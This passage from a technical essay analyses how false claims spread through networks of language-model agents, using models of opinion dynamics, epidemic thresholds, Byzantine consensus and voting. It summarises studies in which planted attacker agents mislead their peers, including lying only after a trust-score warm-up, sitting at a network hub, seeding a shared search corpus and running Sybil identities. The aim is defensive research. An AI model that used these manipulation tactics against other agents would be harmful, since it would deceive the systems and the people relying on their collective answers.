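new belief = γ × first belief + (1 − γ) × [λ × current belief + (1 − λ) × weighted average of peers' beliefs]

Here γ is the agent's stubbornness and λ its inertia, or reluctance to move from whatever it believes now. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied this model to groups of language models containing one attacker that never changes its mind. They show that in the long run γ and λ matter only through a single number, the effective peer pull:

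ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − λ) / [1 − (1 − γ)λ]

ψ is the weight of an agent's peers in its final belief, and the agent's own first belief has the remaining weight, 1 − ψ. If γ is zero, ψ equals 1 regardless of inertia, so agents who are only slow to change their minds all end up with the attacker's belief.

Suppose everyone talks to everyone, the honest agents start out right, and each gives the attacker a share w of its attention. Under the equations of Abedini and colleagues, each honest agent's final belief in the lie is then ψw/[1 − ψ(1 − w)]. Setting ψ = 1 − q and w = z gives the same error formula as before, except that z is now the attacker's share of attention instead of its share of the population.

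In a star network, where all messages pass through a central hub, an attacker at the hub moves the other agents' beliefs a fraction ψ of the way to the lie, regardless of how many agents there are. With ψ = 0.5, one attacker among 100 agents moves the others' beliefs about 1% of the way to the lie if all agents listen to each other equally, but 50% of the way if the attacker is the hub.

To test this, Abedini and colleagues formed groups of four, six or eight agents, one of them an attacker, running on six different language models. The groups discussed 100 multiple-choice questions from each of two benchmarks, one on common sense and one on choosing the right software tool. Each agent first answered alone, then exchanged arguments for ten rounds and reported how likely it thought each option was. The attacker received a random wrong answer and instructions to defend it as its own view. Agents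 could not look anything up during the procedure.

Friedkin and Johnsen's equation, fitted afterwards to the reported beliefs, explained 85% to 98% of their variation, depending on the model and benchmark. When fitted only to rounds up to the seventh, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. This second test is less demanding than it sounds because beliefs usually settled in under ten rounds and may have changed little in the last three.

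Abedini and colleagues measured attack success as the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions that all the honest agents got right when no attacker was present. In groups of six, attack success averaged 65% with the attacker at the hub of a star, 33% when everyone talked to everyone, and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star. The order matches the prediction, but the last two rates are higher than expected. If the 65% at the hub means ψ is about 0.65, equal attention to all peers would give roughly 27% in the fully connected group and 14% at the edge. The comparison is rough, since changed answers aren't the same as degrees of belief, but the higher rates could plausibly arise because a persuasive attacker gets more than an equal share of attention.

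Increasing the group from four to eight agents generally reduced attack success, though less so when the attacker was at the hub. Prompting honest agents to be more stubborn and persuasive usually helped too. The smallest model, Ministral 3 14B, remained highly vulnerable under every prompt.

### Why stubbornness is no substitute for checking

This measure of attack success counts only agents who started out right, so it misses the downside of stubbornness, which is that stubborn agents resist correction as firmly as deception. Suppose a fifth of the honest agents start out wrong, everyone talks to everyone, and the attacker gets 10% of their attention. With ψ = 0.5, the average belief in the lie settles at 27%, compared with 9% when all of them start out right. Making the agents much more stubborn (ψ = 0.1) lowers the average only to 21%, because hardly any of those who started out wrong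 change their minds. Checking with q = 0.9 would lower it to 1% from the same starting point.

Knowledge and stubbornness can go together in practice, since people who know the answer have good reason not to change their minds. Friedkin said in a UC Santa Barbara news item that people who know a topic well are hard to sway. He added that a person can be "highly charismatic, but ignorant". The most stubborn member of a group may have read the sign correctly or misread it, and its peers cannot tell which from its stubbornness.

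Abedini and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and note that stubborn agents also find it harder to agree. They propose reducing the attacker's influence instead. The system's owner scores each agent on questions whose answers the owner already knows, and attaches the score to every message the agent sends. The other agents are told to follow the peers with the highest scores instead of a simple majority. One version sets the scores in a warm-up of ten questions and then freezes them. An agent's score is the square of its accuracy, so 80% correct gives a score of 0.64. Another version has no warm-up and updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. A third combines the two.

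The table gives attack success averaged over the network shapes and both benchmarks. The "patient" attacker uses an on-off attack, lying only after the warm-up.

| Model | No defence | Warm-up only | Warm-up only, patient attacker | Warm-up and random updates, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
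| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The trust scores worked well against an attacker that lied from the start. Against one that waited until after the warm-up to lie, frozen scores were much worse than no defence, because the honest agents had instructions to believe the agent with the best record. The attacker knew which questions belonged to the warm-up, which Abedini and colleagues describe as the worst case. Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions undid much of this harm, but only the groups running on Ministral and Qwen3 did better than with no trust scores.

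The owner's answer key serves as the direct checks here, and the scores pass the results to agents that cannot check for themselves. If the owner had scored agents by how often they agreed with the majority, the members who were right would have scored lower in a group that had already accepted the lie.

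## When checking stops a false claim from spreading

In the voter model without checks, each misled agent misleads one other on average (R = 1), so any checking at all pushes R below 1. But an agent that posts a claim in a shared channel can mislead several others at once. Let R₀ be the number it misleads on average when nobody checks. If every recipient checks the claim before repeating it, and finds the truth with probability q, then

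R = (1 − q)R₀

The claim dies out if R is below 1, which requires

q > 1 − 1/R₀

If each misled agent would otherwise mislead three others (R₀ = 3), q has to exceed 67%. The threshold is 50% for R₀ = 2 and 90% for R₀ = 10. Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate what share of a population must be immune before a disease stops spreading.

Checking that falls short of the threshold can still keep many agents from believing a lie. Suppose R₀ = 3 and q = 0.5, so that R = 1.5. In a large group where agents meet at random and remember what their checks revealed, a lie that has fooled one agent has about a 42% chance of dying out. If it takes off, it reaches about 58% of the group and fools half of those it reaches. Without checks, it would reach 94% and fool all of them. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) criticizes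 the basic epidemic model for predicting near-universal exposure whenever R₀ exceeds 1, since real misinformation often spreads slowly and incompletely. That criticism applies mainly to claims far above the threshold.

A more serious limitation is that the formula treats every message as a separate attempt to persuade. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of 32 language-model agents, models each agent's answer as a response to all the messages in its inbox together. The groups' transition point depends on how many agents start on each side. If one false message rarely persuades anyone but several together do, a lie can die out when planted in one agent but persist when planted in many at once.

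### When corrections spread too

So far, an agent that discovers the truth has merely stopped repeating the lie. Tambuscio, Ruffo and colleagues (2015), in *Fact-checking Effect on Viral Hoaxes*, let it spread the correction as well. Each agent in their model is a believer, who spreads the hoax, a fact-checker, who spreads the correction, or susceptible, with no view either way. Apart from the overall spreading rate, three numbers govern what happens:

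- The credibility a, between 0 and 1, tilts susceptible agents towards the hoax. Each believer among an agent's neighbours counts with weight 1 + a and each fact-checker with weight 1 − a.
- The verification probability v is the chance per step that a believer checks the hoax and becomes a fact-checker.
- The forgetting probability f is the chance per step that a believer or fact-checker forgets the matter and becomes susceptible again.

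To find the threshold, suppose that the hoax is almost extinct, so that nearly everyone with a view is a fact-checker. Once the number of agents with a view has settled down, a fraction f of them forget at each step and the same number of susceptible agents replace them. Each fact-checker therefore recruits f replacements per step on average. A believer is (1 + a)/(1 − a) times as influential, so it recruits f(1 + a)/(1 − a). It stops believing with probability f + v(1 − f), by forgetting or, if it hasn't forgotten, by verifying. The hoax dies out if believers stop faster than they recruit, which gives

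v > 2af / [(1 − a)(1 − f)]

This version, in which an agent verifies only if it has not just forgotten, follows *Network Segregation in a Model of Misinformation and Fact-checking* (Tambuscio, Oliveira and colleagues, 2018). In the 2015 paper, forgetting and verifying are mutually exclusive events within a step, so believers stop with probability f + v and the published threshold is 2af/(1 − a). The 2018 paper gives a threshold only for the special case v = 1 − a, where agents are less likely to check more credible claims. In that case, the hoax dies out if f ≤ (1 − a)²/(1 + a²). Substituting v = 1 − a into the earlier formula for this version gives the same condition.

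The table shows the thresholds for f = 0.1. Its second column gives R₀, the number of new believers that one believer recruits before it forgets the claim. R₀ applies to a believer that never verifies the claim, when nearly everyone else with a view is a fact-checker.

| Credibility a | R₀ | Required v, 2015 version | Required v, 2018 version | Required chance of verifying before forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
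| 0.3 | 1.9 | 8.6% | 9.5% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 20% | 22% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 80% | 89% | 89% |

The required v can look low because it applies to a single step, while a believer who never verifies keeps its belief for ten steps on average. The last column, which equals 1 − 1/R₀ as in the simple threshold, is more comparable to q. A hoax with three times the pull of its correction dies out only if more than two-thirds of believers eventually check it.

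The spreading rate doesn't appear in the threshold because faster spreading helps the hoax and the correction equally. This depends on fact-checkers being as willing to talk as believers. If agents check the hoax but don't share the correction, they don't win over others who might come to believe the hoax, and the threshold no longer holds.

If agents check too little, the hoax persists at a steady level. With a spreading rate of 0.5, f = 0.1 and v = 0.05, the equations of Tambuscio and colleagues predict that 23% of agents believe the hoax when a = 0.3 and 52% when a = 0.8. Their simulations behaved similarly on two kinds of artificial network and on a real network of about 4,000 Facebook users.

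Forgetting favours the hoax because it undoes past checks and returns agents to the state in which the hoax has the advantage. When v = 1 − a, hoaxes with credibility up to about 0.63 die out at f = 0.1, but only those below about 0.10 do at f = 0.8. Forgetting also changes the effect of separating gullible agents from sceptical ones. Tambuscio and colleagues found that at f = 0.1, separation increased the number of believers because links between the groups had been bringing corrections to the gullible. At f = 0.8, the links mostly carried the hoax to the sceptics, so cutting them protected the sceptics but hardly changed the total number of believers.

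Other work suggests that the shape of the network matters more than this in an unsegregated population. *Misinformation Dissemination* (Karimi, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2024) simulated the same model and found more believers in denser networks at every level of gullibility tested. In one segregated network, adding links within a minority of 20% raised the share of believers in the majority from about 2% to 10%. The formula gives 23% for the same settings at any density, so it may overstate how much checking a sparse network needs. *Spatial Games of Fake News* (2022) suggests that the formula may instead understate it. That paper used a game-theoretic model to estimate that network structure makes misinformation two to three times as resistant to fact-checking. The thresholds in the table are therefore better for comparing claims than for setting a checking rate in a particular network.

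### Manipulators who plant the lie again

A threshold for extinction matters less if manipulators can restart the lie whenever it dies out. Tambuscio and colleagues briefly explored this by injecting the hoax periodically, which produced repeated bursts of belief.

Epidemiologists face the same problem with diseases that people catch from animals but rarely pass to each other. Each new introduction from animals starts a chain of infections that ends by itself. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, call these "stuttering chains". From monkeypox cases recorded in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1980 and 1984, they estimated R at 0.30, far below the threshold, but people kept catching the disease from animals.

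One misled agent misleads R others on average, who mislead R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, each lie that fools a first agent therefore fools an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) agents in total. Suppose R₀ = 3 and each of ten manipulators tells the lie to one honest agent every day.

| q | R | First agents fooled per day | Average chain | Total fooled per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
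| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

All three rows are below the threshold, but the harm differs by a factor of about 20. With 100 manipulators in a large group, every total would be ten times as high, while the threshold for q would stay at 67%. Crossing the threshold limits how much honest agents amplify each lie. The number of manipulators the group can withstand still depends on how much error is acceptable, as with the steady error level under permanent manipulators.

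The number of agents fooled also varies widely from one lie to the next. If the number of others that each agent misleads varies at random around R = 0.9 (following a Poisson distribution), chains average 10 agents with a standard deviation of 30. A few lies fool a great many agents, though most fool only a few. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found much more variation than this in how many people each monkeypox patient infected. With that much variation and the same R, the standard deviation would be nearly 60. A group that cannot tolerate a large outbreak therefore needs to keep R well below 1.

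Manipulators may not even have to return if their messages remain available. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, put one manipulative language-model agent among five honest ones and gave them all a searchable collection of web pages. The manipulator published articles supporting a made-up claim, and honest agents who accepted it published more. The researchers removed the manipulator at round five, and by round ten acceptance of the claim had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, on both small models they tested.

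The honest agents could search for evidence throughout, but the original pages never mentioned the made-up entities and the articles that did supported the lie, so searching was a poor direct check. Reminding agents from the start to think independently and judge the evidence lowered final acceptance only from 84.4% to 79.7%. Adding articles that refuted the claim from round six lowered it to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every honest agent lowered it to 27.8%. The late corrections worked better than the early reminder, probably because they gave the agents new evidence.

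### Rejecting a claim or retracting it

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, distinguish checks by when they happen. An agent can look up the facts before it hears the claim, reject the claim after hearing it but before repeating it, or retract it after repeating it. For a group in which everyone has the same number of links and behaves alike, their formula for R amounts to

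R = (share not protected in advance) × (1 − q) × (exposures before retraction)

Here q is the chance that an agent rejects the claim before repeating it. Niu and colleagues instead use q for the product of the first two factors, so a high q in their paper means that agents are easy to mislead.

Suppose nobody has looked up the bridge in advance and a misled agent exposes three others to the false claim before it retracts. Rejecting half of all claims reduces R from 3 to 1.5, and so does retracting twice as fast. Either one alone leaves R above 1, so the claim keeps spreading, but together they reduce R to 0.75 and the claim dies out. Although both reduce R equally, an agent that rejects the claim never believes it, while an agent that retracts it may already have sent the lorry across the bridge.

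More links between agents give a false claim more ways to spread, but honest agents also need links to pool what they know. Niu and colleagues calculated both effects for 32 agents. Each agent receives a private signal that is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote over its own and its neighbours' signals. It needs 16 neighbours to be right at least 90% of the time. But a misled agent exposes each neighbour to the false claim 0.12 times on average before retracting it, so with k neighbours R = (1 − q) × 0.12k.

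With 16 neighbours, R is below 1 only if q exceeds 48%. If q is one-third, no network can be both accurate enough and safe. If q is two-thirds, agents can have between 16 and 24 neighbours, and if it is five-sixths, everyone can talk to everyone. Niu and colleagues proved that giving every agent exactly the minimum number of links produces the lowest R of any sufficiently accurate network. The calculation assumes that the agents' signals are independent. If the signals tend to be wrong together, the vote is less accurate, and agents need more neighbours or cannot reach 90% accuracy.

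The threshold is not sharp in a group this small. Niu and colleagues simulated 500 outbreaks at each setting and counted how often the claim misled at least seven of the 32 agents. With q at two-thirds, it did so in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours (R = 0.64) and 19.6% with 30 neighbours (R = 1.2). With q at one-third and 30 neighbours, R was 2.4, but the claim still misled fewer than seven agents in about 42% of runs.

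Extra links raise R only if they increase the total number of exposures. If an agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, each link carries less, and R is the same for every network. Limiting how much agents send could therefore contain a lie without cutting any links. In the simulations, however, the chance of a large outbreak still varied with the number of neighbours.

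Niu and colleagues tested the effect of links on real models by running six copies of grok-4.3 on 36 fictional tasks. Every agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. The researchers planted a false answer in one agent, whose neighbours received it with a stated reliability of 80%. The table shows how many neighbours adopted it.

| Neighbours per agent | Average number who adopted the lie directly | Share of the other five agents ever misled |
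|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33% |

The last column comes from 12 of the tasks, in which the researchers let the lie spread as far as it could. The numbers in the middle column are a third of the number of neighbours. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the source with the higher stated reliability, or answered that it was unsure when the reliabilities were equal. Only two of the six agents, those whose private sources were 74% and 78% reliable, could be misled. Niu and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following rather than a measure of how easily false claims mislead models.

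The fully connected group also shows that an R above 1 at the start doesn't always mean a false claim will keep spreading. The planted answer fooled 1.667 agents on average but went no further, because it had already reached everyone who could be fooled. When agents differ in how carefully they check, a false claim can spread quickly among the careless ones and then stop.

### Corrections that arrive late

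Language-model agents seem to rarely retract claims unless prompted. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted an epidemic model to the spread of a single error through teams of agents. In each round, a misled agent's chance of persuading a given neighbour ranged from 37%, where everyone talked to everyone, to 92% in a chain, while its chance of recovering was at most 2.5%.

In the model, an error starts to grow if the chance of persuasion, multiplied by a measure of how well connected the network is, exceeds the chance of recovery. When every agent has the same number of neighbours, the measure equals that number. For six agents who all talk to one another, the fitted values give a product of 0.37 × 5 = 1.85 and a recovery chance of 0.025. The ratio of the two, R₀, is about 74. It is far larger than the group because a misled agent can keep trying to persuade the same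 five others for 40 rounds on average. Additional checks would have to block nearly 99% of attempts to stop the error from growing. If half of misled agents recovered in each round, blocking 73% would be enough.

The criterion fails for a strictly one-way chain. The connectivity measure is zero because no message returns to the agent that sent it, but an error can still spread to the end of the chain. The criterion also doesn't account for where the error starts. In two star-shaped teams, Xie and colleagues found that an error planted at the hub infected every agent, while one planted at the edge infected 10% or 16% of agents.

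Delay in checking matters most when a claim spreads quickly. *Hoaxy* (2016), a platform for tracking misinformation on Twitter, found a typical lag of about 13 hours between false stories and the articles that checked them. If a claim's audience doubles every three hours, it grows about twentyfold in 13 hours.

A late correction can also push agents past the truth when they are estimating a quantity. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models agents who average their beliefs with their peers' while a verifier pushes each belief back in proportion to an earlier error. In the limiting case where the averaging does nothing to reduce the error,

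new error = current error − c × (error d rounds earlier)

Here c is the strength of the correction and d is its delay. The error dies away only if

c < 2 sin[π / (4d + 2)]

The limit on correction strength is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, about 0.62 with two, and 0.28 with five. A slower verifier therefore has to make weaker corrections.

Suppose the bridge group has believed "40" for several rounds, the true limit is 30, and corrections arrive two rounds late. With c = 0.7, the group's estimate falls past 30, to 33, 26, 19 and 17, because the verifier is still responding to errors the group no longer makes. It then rises to nearly 46, and the swings keep growing. With c = 0.3, the estimate dips to about 27 and returns to 30. Contact with agents who always hold the true value makes the group more stable. If that contact alone would halve the error each round, the limit on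 c for a two-round delay rises from 0.62 to 0.78.

The swings occur because the verifier tells agents how far to move based on where they used to be. A verifier that reports the limit itself, "30 tonnes", would not push an agent past it, however late the report arrives. Agents also can't overshoot the truth on a yes-or-no question, but Itkin shows that error can still rise and fall repeatedly if faulty agents keep adding to it.

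Itkin first tested the formula in simulations where the verifier's push levels off for large errors. With delays of one, two and three rounds, swings began at 1.017 times the predicted limit, the first strength tested above it. In a second test, agents running on six language models estimated numbers while a program calculated a suggested correction for them to follow. The correction strength was 0.5, above the limit for a five-round delay but well below the limit for no delay. With the delay, the group's estimate swung clearly above and below the truth in 58% of runs for one model and at least 96% for the other five. Without it, this happened in at most 4% of runs. The second test shows that language models can pass on an unstable correction, but the program imposed the rule that made it unstable.

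A more realistic test was inconclusive. Itkin had three agents discuss 400 factual questions alongside four fixed peers who gave wrong answers, with a language model as the verifier. The agents often declined to answer, so a five-round delay could have made their errors more or less variable, depending on how the missing answers are filled in. The share of correct answers was about one percentage point higher with the delay on both sets of questions, which could be chance. In the September revision, Itkin also corrected earlier experiments in which most delays were recorded as one round longer than they were. He withdrew an interpretation of a diagnostic that had counted a high but constant error as instability.

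## Asking several peers instead of checking the claim

An agent that can't check a claim directly can protect itself by waiting until several peers have reported it. The rule of Malkhi and colleagues requires reports from t different machines when fewer than t are faulty.

Under this rule, no correct machine will accept an invented update. The first correct machine to accept one would need t reports, and at most t − 1 machines are faulty, so at least one report would have to come from another correct machine. But correct machines report only updates they have accepted, and none of them would have accepted this one yet. The argument holds even if the faulty machines coordinate and tell each peer something different.

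A true update gets through only if at least t correct machines have it from the start, so honest agents with first-hand knowledge must outnumber the liars. Direct checks can supply that knowledge. Suppose a fraction q of honest agents look a claim up successfully, and the rest say nothing until they have enough reports. In a large population, the informed agents make up q(1 − z) of the total and the liars make up z, so a suitable t exists if

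z < q / (1 + q)

The tolerable fraction of manipulative peers is then 9% at q = 0.1 and 33% at q = 0.5, with no honest agent misled. With the same amounts of checking, agents that copied a single peer could tolerate only 0.6% and 5.3%, even with an acceptable error of 5%.

The agents still have to choose t without knowing exactly how many liars there are. A population of 1,000 with q = 0.5 and z = 0.2 has 400 informed agents and 200 liars, so any t from 201 to 400 works. At z = 0.3, the range narrows to 301–350. If t is below the range, agents can accept lies, and if it is above the range, the truth can't spread.

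### What the extra reports cost

Each new acceptance uses up at least t messages. If a machines start with the update and each machine that has accepted it sends F messages per round, the number of machines that have accepted it can grow by a factor of at most 1 + F/t per round. Malkhi and colleagues conclude that reaching all n machines takes a number of rounds of at least the order of

(t/F) log(n/a)

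Suppose ten of 100 machines start with the update, and each machine can send one message per round. If no machine lies (t = 1), the number that have accepted the update can double every round, so four rounds could be enough to update them all. Guarding against four liars (t = 5) limits growth to 20% per round and raises the minimum to 13 rounds. Guarding against nine (t = 10) raises it to 24.

These minimums assume no message is wasted. If machines choose recipients at random, an uninformed machine hears from one of the ten initial holders about once every ten rounds, and sometimes it is one it has already heard from. Collecting five different reports from the initial holders alone would take about 65 rounds on average. Machines that accept the update early shorten the wait for the others, but Malkhi and colleagues found that the slow start causes most of the delay.

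Sending messages to fewer machines spreads an update faster but overloads some of them. Malkhi and colleagues proved that the delay multiplied by the incoming load (the number of messages the busiest machine receives per round) is at least of order tn/a when t is above 2 log n. This is because only a fraction a/n of machines hold the update at first, so a machine typically has to hear from about tn/a peers before t of them are initial holders.

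One of their algorithms arranges the machines in a tree and has every machine send some of its messages to the group at the top. This spreads the update quickly, but in a system of 10,000 machines with t = 16, each machine at the top receives about 52 messages per round when every machine sends one.

Peers that merely stop working are much easier to withstand. *Simple and Optimal Randomized Fault-Tolerant Rumor Spreading* (Doerr, Doerr and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that needs only n − 1 messages for n machines. With high probability, it finishes in time proportional to log n if a fixed fraction of the machines works. One report is enough here because no machine sends false information.

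### What a signature proves

Malkhi and colleagues assume an honest source, but in the Byzantine generals problem, the single commander who sends the order may be a traitor. Lamport and colleagues showed that without signatures, the loyal generals can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of all the generals are traitors.

The simplest case has three generals. The commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says the commander told him to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must obey the loyal commander and attack. If the commander is the traitor and gave them different orders, Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages, so he attacks too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 retreats, and the two loyal lieutenants disagree.

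The result extends to larger groups because each of three generals could simulate up to a third of a larger army. If 3m generals could withstand m traitors, three generals could withstand one, which is impossible. Withstanding m traitors therefore takes at least 3m + 1 generals, and ten agents can withstand three. Lamport and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to approximate agreement, where generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

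With enough generals, the lieutenants can reach agreement by telling one another what the commander said and taking the majority. If there may be several traitors, they also have to tell one another what they heard from the other lieutenants, and so on. For ten generals, the algorithm of Lamport and colleagues requires 81 messages to guard against one traitor and 3,609 to guard against three.

Signatures remove the one-third limit. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message undetected, and that anyone can verify who signed. A lieutenant therefore cannot invent an order from a loyal commander. Each lieutenant signs any order he has not seen before and passes it on. If there are at most m traitors and the commander is one of them, any order signed by m lieutenants must have passed through a loyal one, who has already sent it to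 everyone else. All loyal lieutenants therefore receive the same set of orders and apply the same rule for choosing among them, however many traitors there are.

A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. If a liar at the bridge signs "40 tonnes", everyone can verify that the liar said so. If the liar also signs "30 tonnes", the two messages expose it as dishonest, but nobody can tell from the signatures which number is right.

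The guarantee against any number of traitors also covers only delivering one sender's order. If agents vote on a question, a lying majority still wins, even if every vote is signed.

Signatures are most useful when the signer is a trusted source. If the county signed its engineering records, one copy would be enough, whoever passed it on. Malkhi and colleagues chose not to rely on signatures because these require assumptions about the faulty machines' computing power and add the work of distributing keys and signing every message.

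These guarantees also depend on honest members following the procedure exactly, which language models may not do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), a single Byzantine agent made consensus among language-model agents collapse.

### How many peers to poll

The rule of waiting for t reports requires many reports in large populations because t must exceed the total number of liars. With 10,000 agents and z = 0.2, it takes 2,001 reports. An agent that can accept a small risk of error can poll a random sample instead.

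Suppose an agent polls K random peers and believes the majority, and every honest peer knows the truth. The poll can fail only if at least half the sample is manipulative. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray, puts the chance of this at no more than exp[−2K(½ − z)²]. Keeping it below 1% therefore requires

K ≥ ln(100) / [2(½ − z)²]

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the sample needed, so the table also gives the smallest sample that meets the target under the binomial distribution. The last two binomial figures are approximate.

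| Manipulative fraction z | Peers needed by Hoeffding's bound | Peers needed by binomial calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 26 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 58 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 231 | 130 |
| 0.45 | 922 | 540 |

The number of peers an agent must poll depends on how far z is below one half, and halving that margin quadruples the number needed. At z = 0.5, no sample is large enough. Above one half, polling more peers makes a wrong answer more likely. At z = 0.6, a poll of three gives the wrong answer 65% of the time, and a poll of 231 gives it more than 99% of the time.

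Honest peers who already believe the lie also give false answers. If z = 0.2 and a quarter of honest agents are misled, 40% of answers are false, and the sample needed by Hoeffding's bound rises from 26 to 231. An error level that seemed acceptable when agents acted on the claim can therefore mean that later polls need nine times as many answers.

If 1,000 honest agents each run their own poll with a 1% risk of error, ten of them may be misled. By Hoeffding's bound, at z = 0.2, 64 peers per poll are enough for a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 is misled. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so polling remains practical for large groups.

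In *Scalable Byzantine Reliable Broadcast* (2019), Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues use random samples to deliver a message to thousands of machines when the sender may be Byzantine. The sender's signed message first spreads by gossip. Each machine then queries a random sample of machines about which message they received, and proceeds only if enough of them report the same one. A final stage, also based on samples, makes it very likely that either all correct machines deliver the message or none does.

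Each machine handles a number of messages proportional to the logarithm of the population, whereas earlier methods needed a number proportional to the population itself. The chance of failure falls exponentially as the samples grow, and Guerraoui and colleagues calculate that it can be as low as 10⁻¹⁶ in systems of thousands of machines.

As in the generals problem, the sampled machines confirm only which message they received, not whether it is true. The protocol also requires that machines can choose peers uniformly at random and that attackers do not know which correct machines are communicating with each other. An attacker who knew this could target the peers that a particular machine will ask.

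### One manipulator with many identities

Drawing peers at random protects an agent only if each manipulator appears once in the list. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, considers an attacker that presents itself as many separate participants. Suppose 5% of agents are manipulative and each runs ten identities. They then hold 34% of all identities, and the poll size given by Hoeffding's bound grows from 12 peers to 96. With twenty identities each, they hold 51%, so no poll is large enough.

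Signatures don't prevent this attack. An identity can be just a cryptographic key, and an attacker can make as many keys as it likes. Each signature shows which key signed the message, but not whether two keys belong to the same attacker.

Douceur examined whether agents could expose false identities without help from a trusted authority. An agent can make every identity prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. The agent must also test all identities at the same time, or the attacker can use the same computer to pass the test for one identity after another.

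Agents might instead accept any newcomer that q existing members vouch for. This fails once attackers control q accepted identities, because those identities can vouch for any number of new ones. Even a weak attacker can exploit the rule if honest agents run their tests at different times. The attacker can pass the tests of one group of q agents under one name, then pass the next group's tests under another, and each group will vouch for the name it tested.

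Douceur concludes that large systems need a central authority to certify identities. This authority can be implicit. Some systems, for instance, rely on internet addresses and so depend on whoever allocates them. A company that runs all the agents could certify them with its own register, but an open network where anyone can start another copy of an agent has no such register. On such a network, the fraction of bad identities a group can tolerate is a poor guide to how many attackers it can withstand.

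### Honest peers that make the same mistake

Corroboration can also fail when every peer is a separate agent and none of them lies. The polling formula assumes that honest peers know the truth, or at least that their mistakes are independent. If fifteen models each answered 80% of questions correctly and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right about 99.6% of the time.

Real models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% the vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer.

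Using models from different companies may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions with three wrong options each. Two models picking at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Models from the same developer tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models. Replacing weak peers with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by voting.

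In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) work out how shared errors affect voting rules. In their example, several agents review a request to give a software account write access to a live system. Each agent follows the voting protocol and signs its own verdict. Enough of them approve the request, but the change breaks a security rule that they all missed. He and Yu call these agents honest because they follow the protocol, even though their judgement is wrong.

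Suppose a group of N agents contains up to f manipulators, up to c honest agents might endorse the same false claim, and up to u honest agents might fail to endorse a true one. He and Yu's conditions for a rule that requires t endorsements are then

f + c < t ≤ N − f − u

The first inequality keeps false claims out, and the second lets true ones through even if the manipulators refuse to endorse them. For the ten agents at the bridge, f = 2 and u = 5, because five agents haven't read the sign. With c = 0, only t = 3 works, and with c = 1 no threshold does.

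He and Yu give an example with made-up figures in which one of seven agents is a manipulator. If the agents are copies of one model and up to five honest ones might approve the same bad change, blocking it requires a threshold of seven approvals. But if up to two honest agents might fail to approve a good change, a good change is guaranteed only four. In a more varied group, where at most two honest agents might approve the same bad change and at most one might fail to approve a good one, a threshold of five works. A threshold of four would also block bad changes, but the manipulator could then get two conflicting changes approved by voting for both.

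Adding more copies of the same model doesn't solve the problem. If a shared flaw makes all the copies approve a false claim 3% of the time, and the copies can reach the threshold by themselves, the risk stays at 3% or more however many copies join the vote. This risk depends on how often many agents make the same mistake at once, which their average error rate doesn't measure.

A manipulator can also look for claims that honest agents tend to get wrong. Suppose z = 0.25 and 5% of honest agents are wrong about a typical claim, so that 29% of answers to a poll are false. If the manipulator finds a claim that 35% of honest agents get wrong, 51% of answers are false and a large poll will usually fail. Error rates measured on typical cases no longer apply when an adversary chooses the cases, as He and Yu warn.

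They also prove that no rule based only on counting and authenticating endorsements can guarantee that accepted claims are true. The group also needs something like a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a justified limit on how many honest agents can be wrong together.

### Looking it up when most peers lie

A reliable record helps a group withstand manipulation because manipulators don't control what it contains. An honest agent that looks up every fact itself will be right even if all its peers lie. The question is how many of these lookups honest agents can safely leave to one another.

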